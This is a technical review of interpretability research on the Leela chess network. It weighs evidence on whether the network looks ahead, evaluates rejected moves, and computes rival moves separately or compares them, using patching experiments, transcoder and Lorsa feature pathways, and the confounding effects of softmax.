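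Material had a much stronger effect. White was winning in all of the correctly solved problems, but the average win probability fell to zero as White's material deficit grew. A player who had calculated the mate would ignore the deficit.

Leela also solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, whereas deeper mates are harder for humans and search engines. p.b. suggested that short compositions have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make beautiful.

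p.b. took all this to mean that Leela recognises tactical motifs that might add up to something, without determining the winning combination. The post grants that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would give the same results. It nevertheless rules out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success at solving puzzles or predicting results. p.b. added that the findings had hardly shifted the views p.b. started with.

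### The replies

Jenner thought the problems were too hard. He guessed that in many of them Leela doesn't really work out what is going on and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. His group had used the tiny Leela network to filter out such lucky guesses. He offered to test predictions on p.b.'s dataset. p.b. had considered such a filter but expected critics to object that this means selecting puzzles transformers are bad at and then finding that bigger transformers are bad at them too.

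Jenner and p.b. were closer on the overall conclusion than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead provides only a small part of Leela's strength, and objected mainly to "ruling out" a larger role on the basis of such particular puzzles. p.b. argued that a search algorithm needs less stored knowledge than pattern recognition does, so a network that was learning to search should start to lose knowledge at some point in training, as small networks do when they stop memorising a toy task and learn a rule. p.b. doubted that this happens in Leela, and Jenner agreed that Leela has probably not reached any such turning point. He preferred a different scale, from a literal look-up table to brute-force tree search without heuristics, with Leela far from both ends.

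p.b. also suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach mate. Learned look-ahead should transfer to these much better than patterns from competitive play. Jenner expected fine-tuning to be faster than training from scratch, though mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, and p.b. conceded that the result would be hard to interpret.

The depth result is the weakest part of the test. p.b. attributes it to short compositions having stranger first moves, but that would mean depth and difficulty are mixed up in the data. On ordinary Lichess puzzles the trend is reversed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later Leela network BT4, without search, solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. If solving a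 puzzle requires getting every move right, some decline is expected even at a constant success rate per move, but the implied rate still falls from 99.6% to about 93%. This isn't evidence of look-ahead either, because long patterns are presumably rarer in training than short ones, so recognition also predicts a decline.

The win probabilities are harder to dismiss. A mate in two ends on the third move, counting Black's reply, which is well within the range where Jenner's group found look-ahead. Yet the value head gave a win probability of about 40% there as well. One possible reason is that composed mates in two typically start with a quiet move, after which Black has many replies and White has a different mate against each. The look-ahead researchers have found in Leela follows a line with one expected reply.

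### What a wrong win probability counts against

The test most directly addresses whether the network values its moves and compares them. If it valued one move as a forced mate, the value head should rate the position as a win. In the unsolved problems, the winning move was among the rejected moves, and the value head gave White about 30%. So if the network evaluated that move, either it didn't rate it as winning or that rating didn't reach the value head.

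That is evidence against accurate values, but much weaker evidence against rough ones, since a network could rate one move "promising" and another "dull", pick the first, and still put White's chances at 40%. The values might also be in a part of the network that only the policy head uses.

The test is only weak evidence against the claim about continuations. The network might encode the rook's follow-up on h4 without encoding that it is mate, and even that could be enough to rank the right move above the others. In at least some of the puzzles used by Jenner's group, information about the continuation does reach both heads. The test is no evidence against the claim that the network has information specific to a move. Picking the one winning move in half of these problems would be very hard without such information, and recognising a pattern is one way to have it.

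A single winning move determines the correct win probability, so the test also doesn't show whether a network evaluates losing moves, which make up most of the moves it rejects.

A result from Sandmann and colleagues tests more directly whether the network compares the values of moves. They studied puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. When they ran the value head on the position after each move, it gave better winning chances after the correct move than after the network's choice in 97.0% of the puzzles. If the network had compared such values before choosing, it would have played the correct move in those puzzles. But these values were easier to compute, because the move was already on the board and the network had a whole new pass to assess it, so the first pass may never have contained them. In the same puzzles, the continuation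 of the rejected move still affects its score, which suggests that a network can represent a continuation without comparing values effectively.

### Separate computations for each candidate

Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel. They replaced each attention and feed-forward step with an approximation built from 16,384 components called features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Many features have a meaning that people can recognize, such as a square from which the player's queen could give mate. For a given move, the researchers collect the features that most influence its probability and trace how these affect one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

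They argue that the two leading moves in a position depend on largely different features, and that features interact more strongly within a pathway than across pathways. The policy head offers a natural explanation. The network only has to get information about a move to the squares where it starts and lands, so it doesn't have to relate that move to any other. In the later layers, the influential features do gather on those squares.

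A pathway can include future moves. For the knight sacrifice on g6, Lin and colleagues found features for the rook's attack on h4 that feed back into g6, along with features for the pawn that guards g6. In another position, BT4 rejects a mate in one, but the pathway for that move still includes the bishop's control of the mating square. On the parallel view, the network processes a rejected move separately, gives it a lower logit, and compares it with the other candidates only in the softmax.

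A commenter under Jenner's announcement had expected something like this, reasoning that language models can compute several answers at once, so a network that can look ahead along one line should be able to follow several in parallel. How many it can follow is still an open question. Lin and colleagues concentrated on moves with a probability above 25%, of which a position can have at most three, and their statistics compare only the top two. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that the knight's move to h4, with a probability of 0.5%, has its own pathway.

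### Rival lines in competition

Cruz holds that the network considers several lines and compares them. His main evidence comes from positions where two first moves are about equally likely. Disturbing the 3rd move of one line often makes the other line's first move more probable, much as a player comparing two plans would favour one after finding a problem with the other. Cruz adds that the mechanism looks general, because head L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This would be odd if the network had memorised each combination separately.

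He concedes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. p.b. could accept the L12H12 result as a sign of a broad pattern. The parallel view can also account for the competition between the lines, as an effect of softmax. The idea of weighing goes beyond these two views only if it means that one line affects the other's logit.

None of these authors has discussed every kind of rejected move, so parts of the table extend their views to the kinds they left out.

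| View | Disturbing the rejected move's continuation | Removing a rival's computation | A move with almost no probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (p.b.) | Changes the move's logit only if it affects a learned pattern or exception. Hiding the bishop that spoils a sacrifice would raise the logit. | Leaves the move's logit unchanged. Its probability rises through softmax. | A pointless move fits no pattern and has no continuation to find. A sacrifice that fails because of a learned exception may have one. |
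| Parallel computation (Lin and colleagues) | Changes the move's logit but hardly affects the logits of its rivals. | Hardly affects the move's logit. Its probability rises through softmax. | Has a weak computation of its own, or none. The view doesn't settle which. |
| Alternatives considered (Cruz) | Changes the move's logit and also those of its rivals. | Changes the move's logit, because the score depended partly on the comparison. | Takes part in the comparison if the network weighs all moves, but not if it weighs only the leading ones. |

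## Whether the runner-up's continuation affects the choice

In an interview with Jenner, Filan described an experiment he would like to see. The player can force mate by starting with either a knight move or a rook move, and the network's top choice is the knight move. A researcher then intervenes so that the network no longer predicts the knight's mate. If the network switches to the rook move, its choice depends on a predicted future move in a structured way. Jenner had only a few informal trials to report. Cruz ran a similar experiment on several hundred puzzles, and his claim that the network weighs alternatives rests mainly on the results.

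### Two lines of play in one position

Lichess annotates only the best line, so Cruz let the network supply the other one: the reply it expects after the candidate move, and then the follow-up it expects after that reply. He kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

- The principal variation is three moves long and doesn't end in checkmate. (Cruz had noticed that Leela behaves differently when a mate is likely.)
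- Leela gives at least 30% to each of two first moves, and one of them is the correct move.
- After either first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and after that reply at least 70% to one follow-up.
- The two first moves and the two follow-ups land on four different squares, and each follow-up lands on a different square from the reply before it.
- The tiny network gives the correct move less than 5% and the opponent's reply at least 70%.
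- Some small change to the position spoils both first moves.

Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 passed, or about one in 6,700.

Cruz calls a corrupted position "viable for both branches" if both moves pass the filters from Jenner's group, meaning that each stays legal but drops below 10% in the large network. One added pawn or displaced piece therefore has to ruin both lines, so the sample probably favours positions where the two lines share a weakness.

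Cruz labels the more probable first move A and the runner-up B. He describes them as about equally good, but only the probabilities Leela gives them are similar. A Lichess puzzle has only one good first move, so one of the two is a mistake. B is either a tempting error or, when Leela ranks the error first, the correct move. The experiment is therefore more informative about rejected moves than Jenner's informal trial, in which both moves won.

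### Effects on the other move

Suppose A puts the queen on h5, with a follow-up on h7, and B puts a knight on d5, with a follow-up on c7. Cruz patched in activations from the corrupted position, one square in one layer at a time, and recorded the log odds of both first moves.

Patching d5, where B lands, consistently and strongly raised the log odds of A, and patching h5 did the same for B. Patching c7, where B's follow-up lands, also often raised the log odds of A, and patching h7 often raised those of B. Cruz adds that corrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to pick the other, which is close to the switch Filan had in mind.

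Cruz plots these effects by layer but doesn't give their averages in the text. He says they cover a smaller range than in puzzles with a single line, largely because the probability is split between two moves. The 10% cutoff for corrupted positions may be part of the reason. A move that starts at 50% must lose at least 2.2 in log odds to fall below 10%, while a move that starts at 30% only has to lose 1.35, so patching may transfer a smaller drop. The effects of B's squares are strongest in the groups of puzzles where head L12H12 also matters most.

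### Why A rises when B falls

The policy head's design makes the result for d5 nearly automatic. It computes the logit of B, the knight move, from the vectors on d5 and on the knight's starting square. The patched vector on d5 comes from a position in which the knight move is unattractive, so in the late layers B's logit will tend to fall. The logit of A, the queen move, doesn't use d5, because the queen lands on h5 and can't start from d5 if the knight can land there. After the last attention step, the patch can therefore raise A's log odds only through softmax. Any network with this policy head would show the effect, even if it represented nothing beyond the first move.

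The result for c7 is more interesting, because neither move starts or lands there. Patching c7 can change B's logit only if later layers carry something from c7 to the squares of the knight move. But again, A's rise needs no further explanation once B's logit has fallen. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all the other moves together have 10%. A's log odds are then ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. If patching c7 lowers B's logit by 1, it divides B's weight in the softmax by e, from 0.45 to 0.166, and the log odds of A become

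$$\ln\frac{0.45}{0.166 + 0.10} = 0.53$$

A's log odds have gone up by 0.73, and its probability from 45% to 63%, although its own logit is exactly what it was.

The size of this effect depends on B's share of the probability that A doesn't have, s = p_B/(1 − p_A). If B's logit falls by d and no other logit changes, A's log odds rise by

$$-\ln\left(1 - s\,(1 - e^{-d})\right)$$

In the example, s is 82%. In a position where the best move has 90% and the runner-up 2%, s is 20%, and the same fall in the runner-up's logit would raise the best move's log odds by only 0.14. Cruz's filter makes the competition between the two moves visible, but it also guarantees some competition, because it requires at least 30% for both moves and so keeps s from falling below 43%. In every one of his puzzles, a fall of 1 in the rival's logit therefore raises the other move's log odds by at least 0.32, unless some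 other logit changes as well.

Cruz's single-line results seem to contain the same effect. In most of those plots, patching squares that belong to neither the line nor the corruption suddenly starts to lower the log odds of the correct move at the last layer. Cruz looked more closely and found that the square responsible was usually the destination of Leela's preferred first move in the corrupted position. Copying that square's vector into the original run presumably makes this other move attractive and so takes probability from the correct move, which few people would describe as the network comparing the two.

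### Measuring logits instead of log odds

If the network compares lines, damaging B's continuation should also raise A's own logit. The table adds such a case to the example, in which A's logit rises by 0.5.

| | Before patching c7 | B's logit falls by 1 | B's logit falls by 1 and A's rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 45% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Probability of B | 45% | 23.1% | 16.4% |
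| All other moves | 10% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Log odds of A | −0.20 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| A's probability divided by that of all other moves | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

A's log odds rise in both cases, so it would be useful to record the raw logits of A and B before and after patching c7. If only B's logit changes, the result supports only the claim that B's score depends on B's continuation. If A's logit also changes, the network links the two lines in some way.

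Raw logits need a reference point, however, because a patch might raise all of them by 0.5, which would look like a gain for A but leave every probability unchanged. Researchers who patch language models have the same problem. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, recommends logits because they reveal components that push particular answers down, which softmax can hide. But it also reports probabilities, partly to separate changes in the answers of interest from a general drift. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts the mean change over all four answer options from the change in the correct answer's logit, in order to count components that help the correct answer by lowering its rivals. A test for comparison has to exclude that effect, because with four options a fall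 of 1 in B's logit would lower the mean by 0.25 and make A look that much better. In chess, the obvious solution is to measure A against the average logit of the legal moves that belong to neither line.

The choice of measure can change a patching result considerably. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, in which one position in the sentence looked much more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

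Cruz's experiment may already contain most of the data needed. He recorded the log odds of both moves, which give the probabilities of A, B and all other moves combined for each puzzle. If the ratio in the last row of the table stays constant when c7 is patched, softmax accounts for A's rise. The ratio has to be checked separately for each puzzle, because averaging log odds doesn't preserve it. The check would be misleading if the patch also changed the logits of the other moves.

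*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that an ordinary patch affects everything computed after it, while path patching lets it affect only one chosen component. A researcher could go further by using path patching to let the corrupted vector on c7 reach only the attention heads that write to h5, then checking whether the queen move's logit changes. Lin and colleagues have since used a different method to measure how strongly the computations for two moves interact.

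### Separate routes through L12H12

Cruz's own results for L12H12 fit separate computation of the two lines better than a comparison between them. He set individual weights of this head to zero in the two-line puzzles and again measured the effect on both moves. The head mainly carried information from the square of each follow-up to the square of the first move in the same line (h7 to h5 and c7 to d5 in the example). He found no significant information flow between the lines, such as from c7 to h5, and concludes that the head processes them independently.

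L12H12 is only one of 360 heads. Smolgen also adjusts the attention weights using the whole board, so information on c7 could in principle change what h5 receives even with no direct attention weight between the two squares. The result makes a comparison in L12H12 unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

L12H12 also links the moves of lines that Leela doesn't play. In puzzles where the correct first move invites a capture on the square it lands on, the head strongly favours moving information from the square of the principal variation's 3rd move to that of its 1st, even when Leela chooses a different move. This is fairly direct evidence that the network connects a rejected move with its continuation. In these cases, though, the rejected move is the correct one, and the attention alone doesn't show how much the information contributes to the move's logit.

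The head seems to prioritize checkmates. When the principal variation ended in mate but Leela preferred another line, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela's top two moves both start a sacrifice that leads to mate, and found none among the four million. He suggests that such positions may be extremely unlikely and may never have occurred in Leela's training. A simpler explanation is that the Lichess database normally excludes positions with two winning first moves.

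Cruz then constructed such positions by hand. In one of them, Leela chose neither mate, but L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of both mating lines, though only weakly. When he changed the position to discourage the rook moves, Leela preferred the mates and the head's attention became much stronger. The head attended from g8 to f7 in one line and from c8 to d7 in the other, as expected, but also from the follow-up of one line to the first move of the other.

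Cruz takes the crossed attention as a sign that the network evaluates several winning lines in a sophisticated way. It is his paper's best hint of a link between lines, but it comes from a few handmade positions. The target squares of the two lines are mirror images across the e-file, so a head that responds to the layout of a mating pattern may simply mix up the two halves. Two mates around the same king could also support each other rather than compete. The stronger attention in the modified position is just as hard to interpret. It may be stronger because the mates have weaker rivals, but Cruz changed the board itself, which may have made the mates easier to detect.

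He also found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. Both follow-ups reinforce the first move, although L12H12's contribution is limited even in the clearest example. One would expect small effects if either mate is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that works as long as at least one of its two inputs is intact. Corrupting one input at a time has no effect, so both look unimportant. In such cases they recommend patching from the original position into the corrupted one, where restoring either input restores the output. Cruz's patching experiments instead corrupt the original run, so they could miss a continuation that has a substitute.

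### The 5th and 7th moves

Cruz's longer puzzles have only one line each, but they give some idea of how far ahead a continuation could matter. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the 5th move's target square noticeably affects the choice of the first move. For the 7th move, the effect is small in most groups, and in one group a probe does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz places the 7th move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

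The strength of the effect depends on where the pieces land. A later move matters most when the opponent has just captured the piece the player last moved and the player then moves to a different square. It matters least when the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved. If all three moves land on different squares, the effect is usually in between. This order holds for the 3rd and 5th moves and roughly for the 7th, so Cruz believes the network handles them with similar mechanisms.

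L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's square directly to the 1st move's square in some groups of puzzles, and to the 3rd move's square in others. Two other heads, L12H17 and L13H3, carry information from the 3rd move to the 1st in five-move puzzles that start with a sacrifice. L12H17 does this mainly when the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares. It matters more in puzzles without a mate, while L12H12 matters more in puzzles with one. L13H3 has a smaller role and tends to matter more in puzzles where the 4th move lands on the same square as the 3rd or the 5th. There are exceptions to these rules. For example, in one group of five-move puzzles, L12H12 mainly carries information from the 3rd move, although Cruz's hypothesis predicts that it would carry it from the 5th.

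The role of the opponent's moves is still unclear, as it was for Jenner's group. Patching the square of the 2nd or 4th move had no significant direct effect in any group where that square was distinct from the others. Yet in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, a probe could read the 2nd and 4th moves from the activations with high accuracy, best at layer 13. So the network contains information about the replies, but patching has not shown that the network uses this information. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the view that the network rejects bad moves by finding the refutation.

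### How far the two-line result reaches

The 609 puzzles are a small sample, and the plotted results cover only 267 of them, in four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 sorted by which moves share a target square. In his single-line analysis, Cruz left out groups with fewer than 50 puzzles, which would have excluded two of these four. The result he shows in the main text comes from the group of 71, in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines, so patching that square can't separate the two replies. Cruz calls the evidence limited and says the effects vary between groups.

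The sample is probably large enough for the modest conclusion that a runner-up's score often depends on the square of its follow-up. Softmax can explain why A benefits, but only if something changes B's logit first. A could also gain directly, which would be an even stronger result. It is much less clear how often this happens outside near-ties. Even among these puzzles, between half and two thirds have a non-negligible difference between the probabilities of the two first moves, which Cruz thinks may explain some of the weaker effects. The sample could not have included a knight move with a probability of 0.5%, or a runner-up to which the opponent has several good replies.

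The patches are also limited in what they can reveal about bad moves. Every corrupted position makes B worse, so patching c7 can remove a reason to play the knight move but is unlikely to remove a reason against it. When A gains from the patch, c7 most likely held information in B's favour. For a tempting mistake, that information would be about the threatened fork on c7, not the reply that spoils it. Testing whether the network also represents the refutation would require the opposite kind of corruption, a small change that makes the mistake work. If patching the square of the opponent's reply from such a position raised the knight move's own logit, information about that reply would have been lowering the logit in the original position.

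## Whether rival moves are computed separately or compared

Cruz's patches replaced everything on a square at once, so they could not isolate what the vector on c7 held about the knight move. Lin and colleagues worked with much smaller units, which let them measure how strongly the computations behind two moves affect each other. Their network, BT4, has 15 layers, like the one studied by Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues, but its vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768 and each layer has 32 attention heads instead of 24, so a mechanism in one network may not exist in the same form in the other.

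### Splitting the layers into features

The feed-forward step of a layer is a small neural network of its own, usually called an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why such a step is hard to trace: a property that a person would recognise is typically spread over a very large number of neurons, each of which transforms its input nonlinearly. A transcoder is a wider substitute that researchers train to give the same output for the same input. In BT4, the transcoder for one layer computes 16,384 activations from the vector on a square, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each surviving activation a scales a fixed output vector d, and the sum approximates the output of the MLP:

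$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i \in \text{top } 30} a_i d_i$$

These components are the features. A researcher can list the few that are active on a square, look up the positions where each is strongest, and work out what it responds to. For instance, one feature in the first layer is active exactly on the player's own pawns.

Attention needs a different substitute. One head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share a single job, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call attention superposition. Their substitute, Lorsa, replaces a few wide heads with thousands of very narrow ones. A narrow head reads a single number v from each square and writes in a single direction. Its activation on square i is

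$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where A_ij is the weight with which square i takes in information from square j. The terms of the sum show directly which squares the activation came from. Again only the strongest heads on each square contribute. In the language models that He and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the narrow heads corresponded to work that several original heads shared, which is a reason for caution about any account that rests on one head, such as L12H12.

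Lin and colleagues trained a Lorsa module of the same size for each layer of BT4, starting from the network's own attention weights and keeping smolgen. They call the heads in these modules features too. Each of the 30 modules has 30 active features on each square, so a position has 57,600 active features, counting a feature once for each square where it is active.

### Building the pathway for one move

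*Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for language models, traces computations through a "replacement model" that has interpretable components in place of some of the original ones. Lin and colleagues adapted the idea to chess. For a given move, they build a reasoning pathway as follows:

1. Run the network on the position and record the active features.
2. Remove one feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the later layers respond, and record how the move's probability changes. Repeat this for every feature.
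3. Keep the features with the most influence on the move, 200 for the case study below and 100 for the overlap statistics.
4. For each pair of these features in different layers, remove the earlier one and measure the relative change in the later one.
5. Draw a link wherever the effect exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.

The removal in steps 2 and 4 changes the vector h on a square to h + αad, with α = −1. A stronger setting of α = −2 takes away twice as much as the feature contributed. The effect of feature i on a later feature j is

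$$\text{Eff}(f_i, f_j; \alpha) = \frac{a_j^{\text{after}} - a_j^{\text{before}}}{a_j^{\text{before}}}$$

The method lets later parts of the network respond to the removal, including by compensating for it. Research on language models often gives this up to simplify the mathematics. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, freezes the attention patterns so that the remaining calculation is linear. If a network compares moves by redirecting attention, freezing the patterns would hide the comparison.

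The substitutes miss part of what the modules compute. Their explained variance is above 0.6 everywhere but lower for attention in the middle layers, so up to about 40% of the variation in a module's output may be outside the features. The gap in attention matters because attention is the only step that can carry information from one move's squares to another's. He and colleagues also found that Lorsa's errors correlate, including in direction, with those of an alternative method on the same layers, so the missing part is probably not random noise.

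### A mate in one that BT4 ranks second

In the main case study, White's queen on h3 can give mate by taking a pawn on h7. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 ranks this move, Qxh7, second at 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7, in which a pawn takes the knight with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7, a capture on the other side of the board.

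Three Lorsa features on h7, in layers 1, 7 and 8, receive information from the bishop's square, d3. When Lin and colleagues cut the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mate fell only to 23.35%. They attribute the small effect to redundancy, since features in different layers can do much the same job and replace each other. The output vectors of the three features point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (two random vectors of this kind average 0.17). Steering all three with α = −2 lowered the probability of the mate to 0.7%. This confirms that the direction matters to the move, but it overstates what the three features normally contribute, because the steering pushes the signal for bishop support below zero instead of just removing it.

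The rook test is more revealing. A feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It is active on g7, where the knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7 to make the pawn look defended, and the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. The log odds fell by 1.37, about five times the effect of cutting the bishop's attention. Several later features about queen attacks on h7 disappeared.

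This intervention adds a reason against a move, whereas Cruz's corrupted positions removed reasons to play one. BT4's score for a move it rejects evidently depends on whether the opponent could capture on the target square. It is debatable whether this means BT4 represents a continuation. The capture would be the second move of the line, but a feature for rook coverage describes the current board, and a recognition account can explain the result as a learned exception for defended squares.

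One of the features that weakened after the copying is in layer 13 and marks squares where the player's queen can give mate. It lost 31.5% of its activation on h7, so it must have been active there before. If the label is right, BT4 had represented the queen's mate on h7 near the end of its pass and still ranked another move higher. A procedure that compared the outcomes of the three captures would have ranked the mate first. The labels need some scepticism, because when Lin and colleagues checked a selection of features against written rules, the precision for some tactical ones was only about 70%.

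### Removing a pawn that has nothing to do with the mate

White also has a pawn on g2. The queen mates on h7 with or without it, but when Lin and colleagues removed the pawn, the network's probability for the mating move rose to 91.7%. Removing only the first-layer feature that marks the pawn had almost the same effect. Because they report the raw logits, this is a rare experiment where the effect of softmax can be separated from changes in a move's own score.

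| | Qxh7 (mate) | fxg7 | Qxd7 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 2.04 / 28.8% | 2.26 / 35.8% | 1.95 / 26.1% | 9.3% |
| Pawn on g2 removed | 3.59 / 91.7% | −2.29 / 0.26% | −1.42 / 0.61% | 7.4% |
| Feature for the pawn removed | 3.53 / 90.6% | −0.79 / 1.20% | −2.24 / 0.28% | 7.9% |

The probabilities in the last column follow from the other columns. They also give the combined softmax weight of the other moves, which rises by less than 20% in both cases (under 0.2 on the logit scale). The logits therefore have a fairly steady reference point, and the changes in the first three columns do not come from a general drift in the logits.

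Most of the mate's gain in probability comes from the fall in its rivals' logits. Through softmax, the fall in the logits of fxg7 and Qxd7 alone would have raised the mate from 28.8% to 73%. But the mate's own logit also rose by 1.55, which should not happen if the network computed each move separately and the change concerned only the rivals.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to "defensive fixation". In their account, the pawn makes White's position seem secure and the network less sensitive to an immediate win. Removing the pawn feature reduces a later feature on h3 by 37%. This later feature is active in queen exchanges, and its activation correlates at 0.52 with whether the player's queen is protected. The researchers infer that the network then treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. A feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen also shifts from g2 to g7, which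 counts against moving the pawn from f6.

These steps explain only a small part of the change. Steering the queen feature directly with α = −2 added 3.62 percentage points to the mate and 2.03 to Qxd7, whereas removing the pawn added 63 points to the mate. Copying the check feature to g7 lowered fxg7 from 35.78% to 32.58%, whereas removing the pawn lowered it to 0.26%. The queen explanation also does not easily explain why the logit for Qxd7 fell by more than 3, since that move uses the same queen from the same square.

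So something unexplained raised the mate's logit. The network might compare moves, so that the failure of the two other captures made the mate look better before the policy head computed any scores. Or the pawn feature might affect each move separately, for instance because attacks near the enemy king were more often right in training when the player's own king was exposed. The pawn is an input to the whole calculation, so changing it can affect all three moves without any of them influencing another. One could distinguish these explanations by removing the pawn feature while holding the features of fxg7 and Qxd7 at their original values. If the mate's logit still rose by about 1.5, the failure of those two captures would not be the cause.

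### What other pathways contain

The remaining case studies all concern moves that BT4 plays, but two bear on how it might treat the rest. In one, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 plays a knight move that stops it. The pathway for that move includes one feature that carries the information that the knight can defend h7, and another that passes this back to the square where the knight will land. BT4 could reject the other moves just by raising the scores of the few that stop the mate. A pathway for a move that allows the mate would show whether BT4 also lowers the scores of such moves, but Lin and colleagues do not give one.

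The other is a difficult middlegame position in which a knight sacrifice on e5 is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives it 42.7%. According to Lin and colleagues, the pathway for this move reflects the opening of the d-file, a later queen check on f7 and a plausible Black reply, queen to e7. Including the reply is notable because patching in Leela's older network showed almost no role for the opponent's reply. However, this is only one position, and the meaning of the features depends on how the researchers interpret them. Lin and colleagues also say that the pathway does not explicitly encode how White's knights work together.

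### How many features the top two moves share

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the top two moves over many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move, V₁ and V₂, and computed the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$O(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

This measure gives lower numbers than one might expect. Two sets of 100 features that share 13 contain 187 different features in total, so their overlap is 7%. The last column of the table shows the averages as approximate counts.

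| Positions | Gap between the top two probabilities | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | any | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided | at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | not specified | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features | – | 0.17% | 0.3 |

In confident positions the runner-up has at most 10%, so the comparison includes moves that the network clearly rejects. Lin and colleagues conclude from these figures that the features are largely separate, and add that the separation is greater when the network is more certain. The higher figure for moves from the same square makes sense because those moves share a source vector in the policy head.

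The low overlap between the two lists of influential features is informative, whereas finding 100 such features for every runner-up proves nothing by itself, because a ranking of active features always has a top 100. However, the overlap may be low largely because the method ranks features by their effect on a move's probability.

Suppose the top move has a probability of 90%, the runner-up 5% and all the others together 5%. A feature that adds 0.1 to the runner-up's logit alone raises its probability by 0.50 percentage points. A feature that adds 0.1 to the logits of both leading moves raises the runner-up by only 0.02 points, because nearly all of the gain goes to the top move. The shared feature adds just as much to the runner-up's logit, but its measured influence is about one twentieth as large, so it is likely to miss the list. In an undecided position with probabilities of 40%, 35%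 and 25%, the same two features raise the runner-up by 2.3 and 0.85 points, so the shared feature is much more likely to make the list. Softmax alone could thus produce a lower overlap in confident positions, even if the network used shared features equally often in both kinds of position.

This argument assumes that a feature has to support a move to join its pathway. The appendix on pruning refers to the features with the "largest influence" but doesn't say whether the direction of that influence matters. It reports that, among randomly chosen features, about as many raise the top move's probability as lower it. If the ranking ignored direction, the overlap would instead approach 100% when two moves hold nearly all the probability, because whatever one gains the other loses, and the same features would top both lists. The reported values are so low that a ranking by support seems more likely.

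Ranking features by their support for each move also misses the features that matter most for a comparison. A feature that raises one move's logit because a rival is worse should support that move and count against the rival. It would therefore appear only on the first move's list and lower the overlap between the two lists.

Redundant features lower the overlap further. The three bishop features carry nearly the same information, but if one move depended mostly on the version in layer 7 and another on the version in layer 8, those features would not count toward the overlap. The top 100 is also a tiny part of the 57,600 active features, so information that contributes a little to many moves at once is unlikely to appear in any move's top 100.

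Ranking features by their effect on raw logits would remove the softmax problem. The difference between the two moves' logits would not be a suitable measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it is insensitive to components that affect both logits, and the shared features in question are such components. Each move's logit would again have to be measured relative to the moves outside the pair.

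### Cohesion and coupling

The other two statistics use the effects of features on one another, so softmax cannot distort them directly, although it still influences which features are in the sets. Cohesion is the average effect of an earlier feature on a later one within the pathway of a single move:

$$C_{\text{oh}}(V_m) = \frac{1}{|E_m|} \sum_{\substack{f_i, f_j \in V_m \\ \ell(f_i) < \ell(f_j)}} \text{Eff}(f_i, f_j; -1)$$

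Here ℓ is the layer of a feature and |E_m| is the number of ordered pairs. Coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each of two pathways:

$$C_{\text{up}}(V_1, V_2) = \mathbb{E}_{(f_i, f_j) \sim V_1 \times V_2}\left[\text{Eff}(f_{\text{up}}, f_{\text{down}}; -1)\right]$$

where "up" and "down" mark whichever of the two comes earlier and later in the network. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling 1.8%. Removing a feature thus changes the later features of its own pathway by two thirds on average and hardly touches those of the rival. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

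This is the best evidence for the parallel view, which predicts low coupling. Cruz measured effects between rival lines in log odds, but softmax can produce these effects even if the moves are computed separately.

However, the architecture would probably produce much of this difference, because it draws a move's features towards the move's starting and target squares. Over 1,000 random positions, the share of the influence on the top move that comes from these two squares rises with depth and is close to 1 in the last layer. Features on the same square can easily affect each other because they read and write the same vector, while features of two moves with different squares can do so only through attention. It would be fairer to compare coupling with the effects between features of the same move on different squares.

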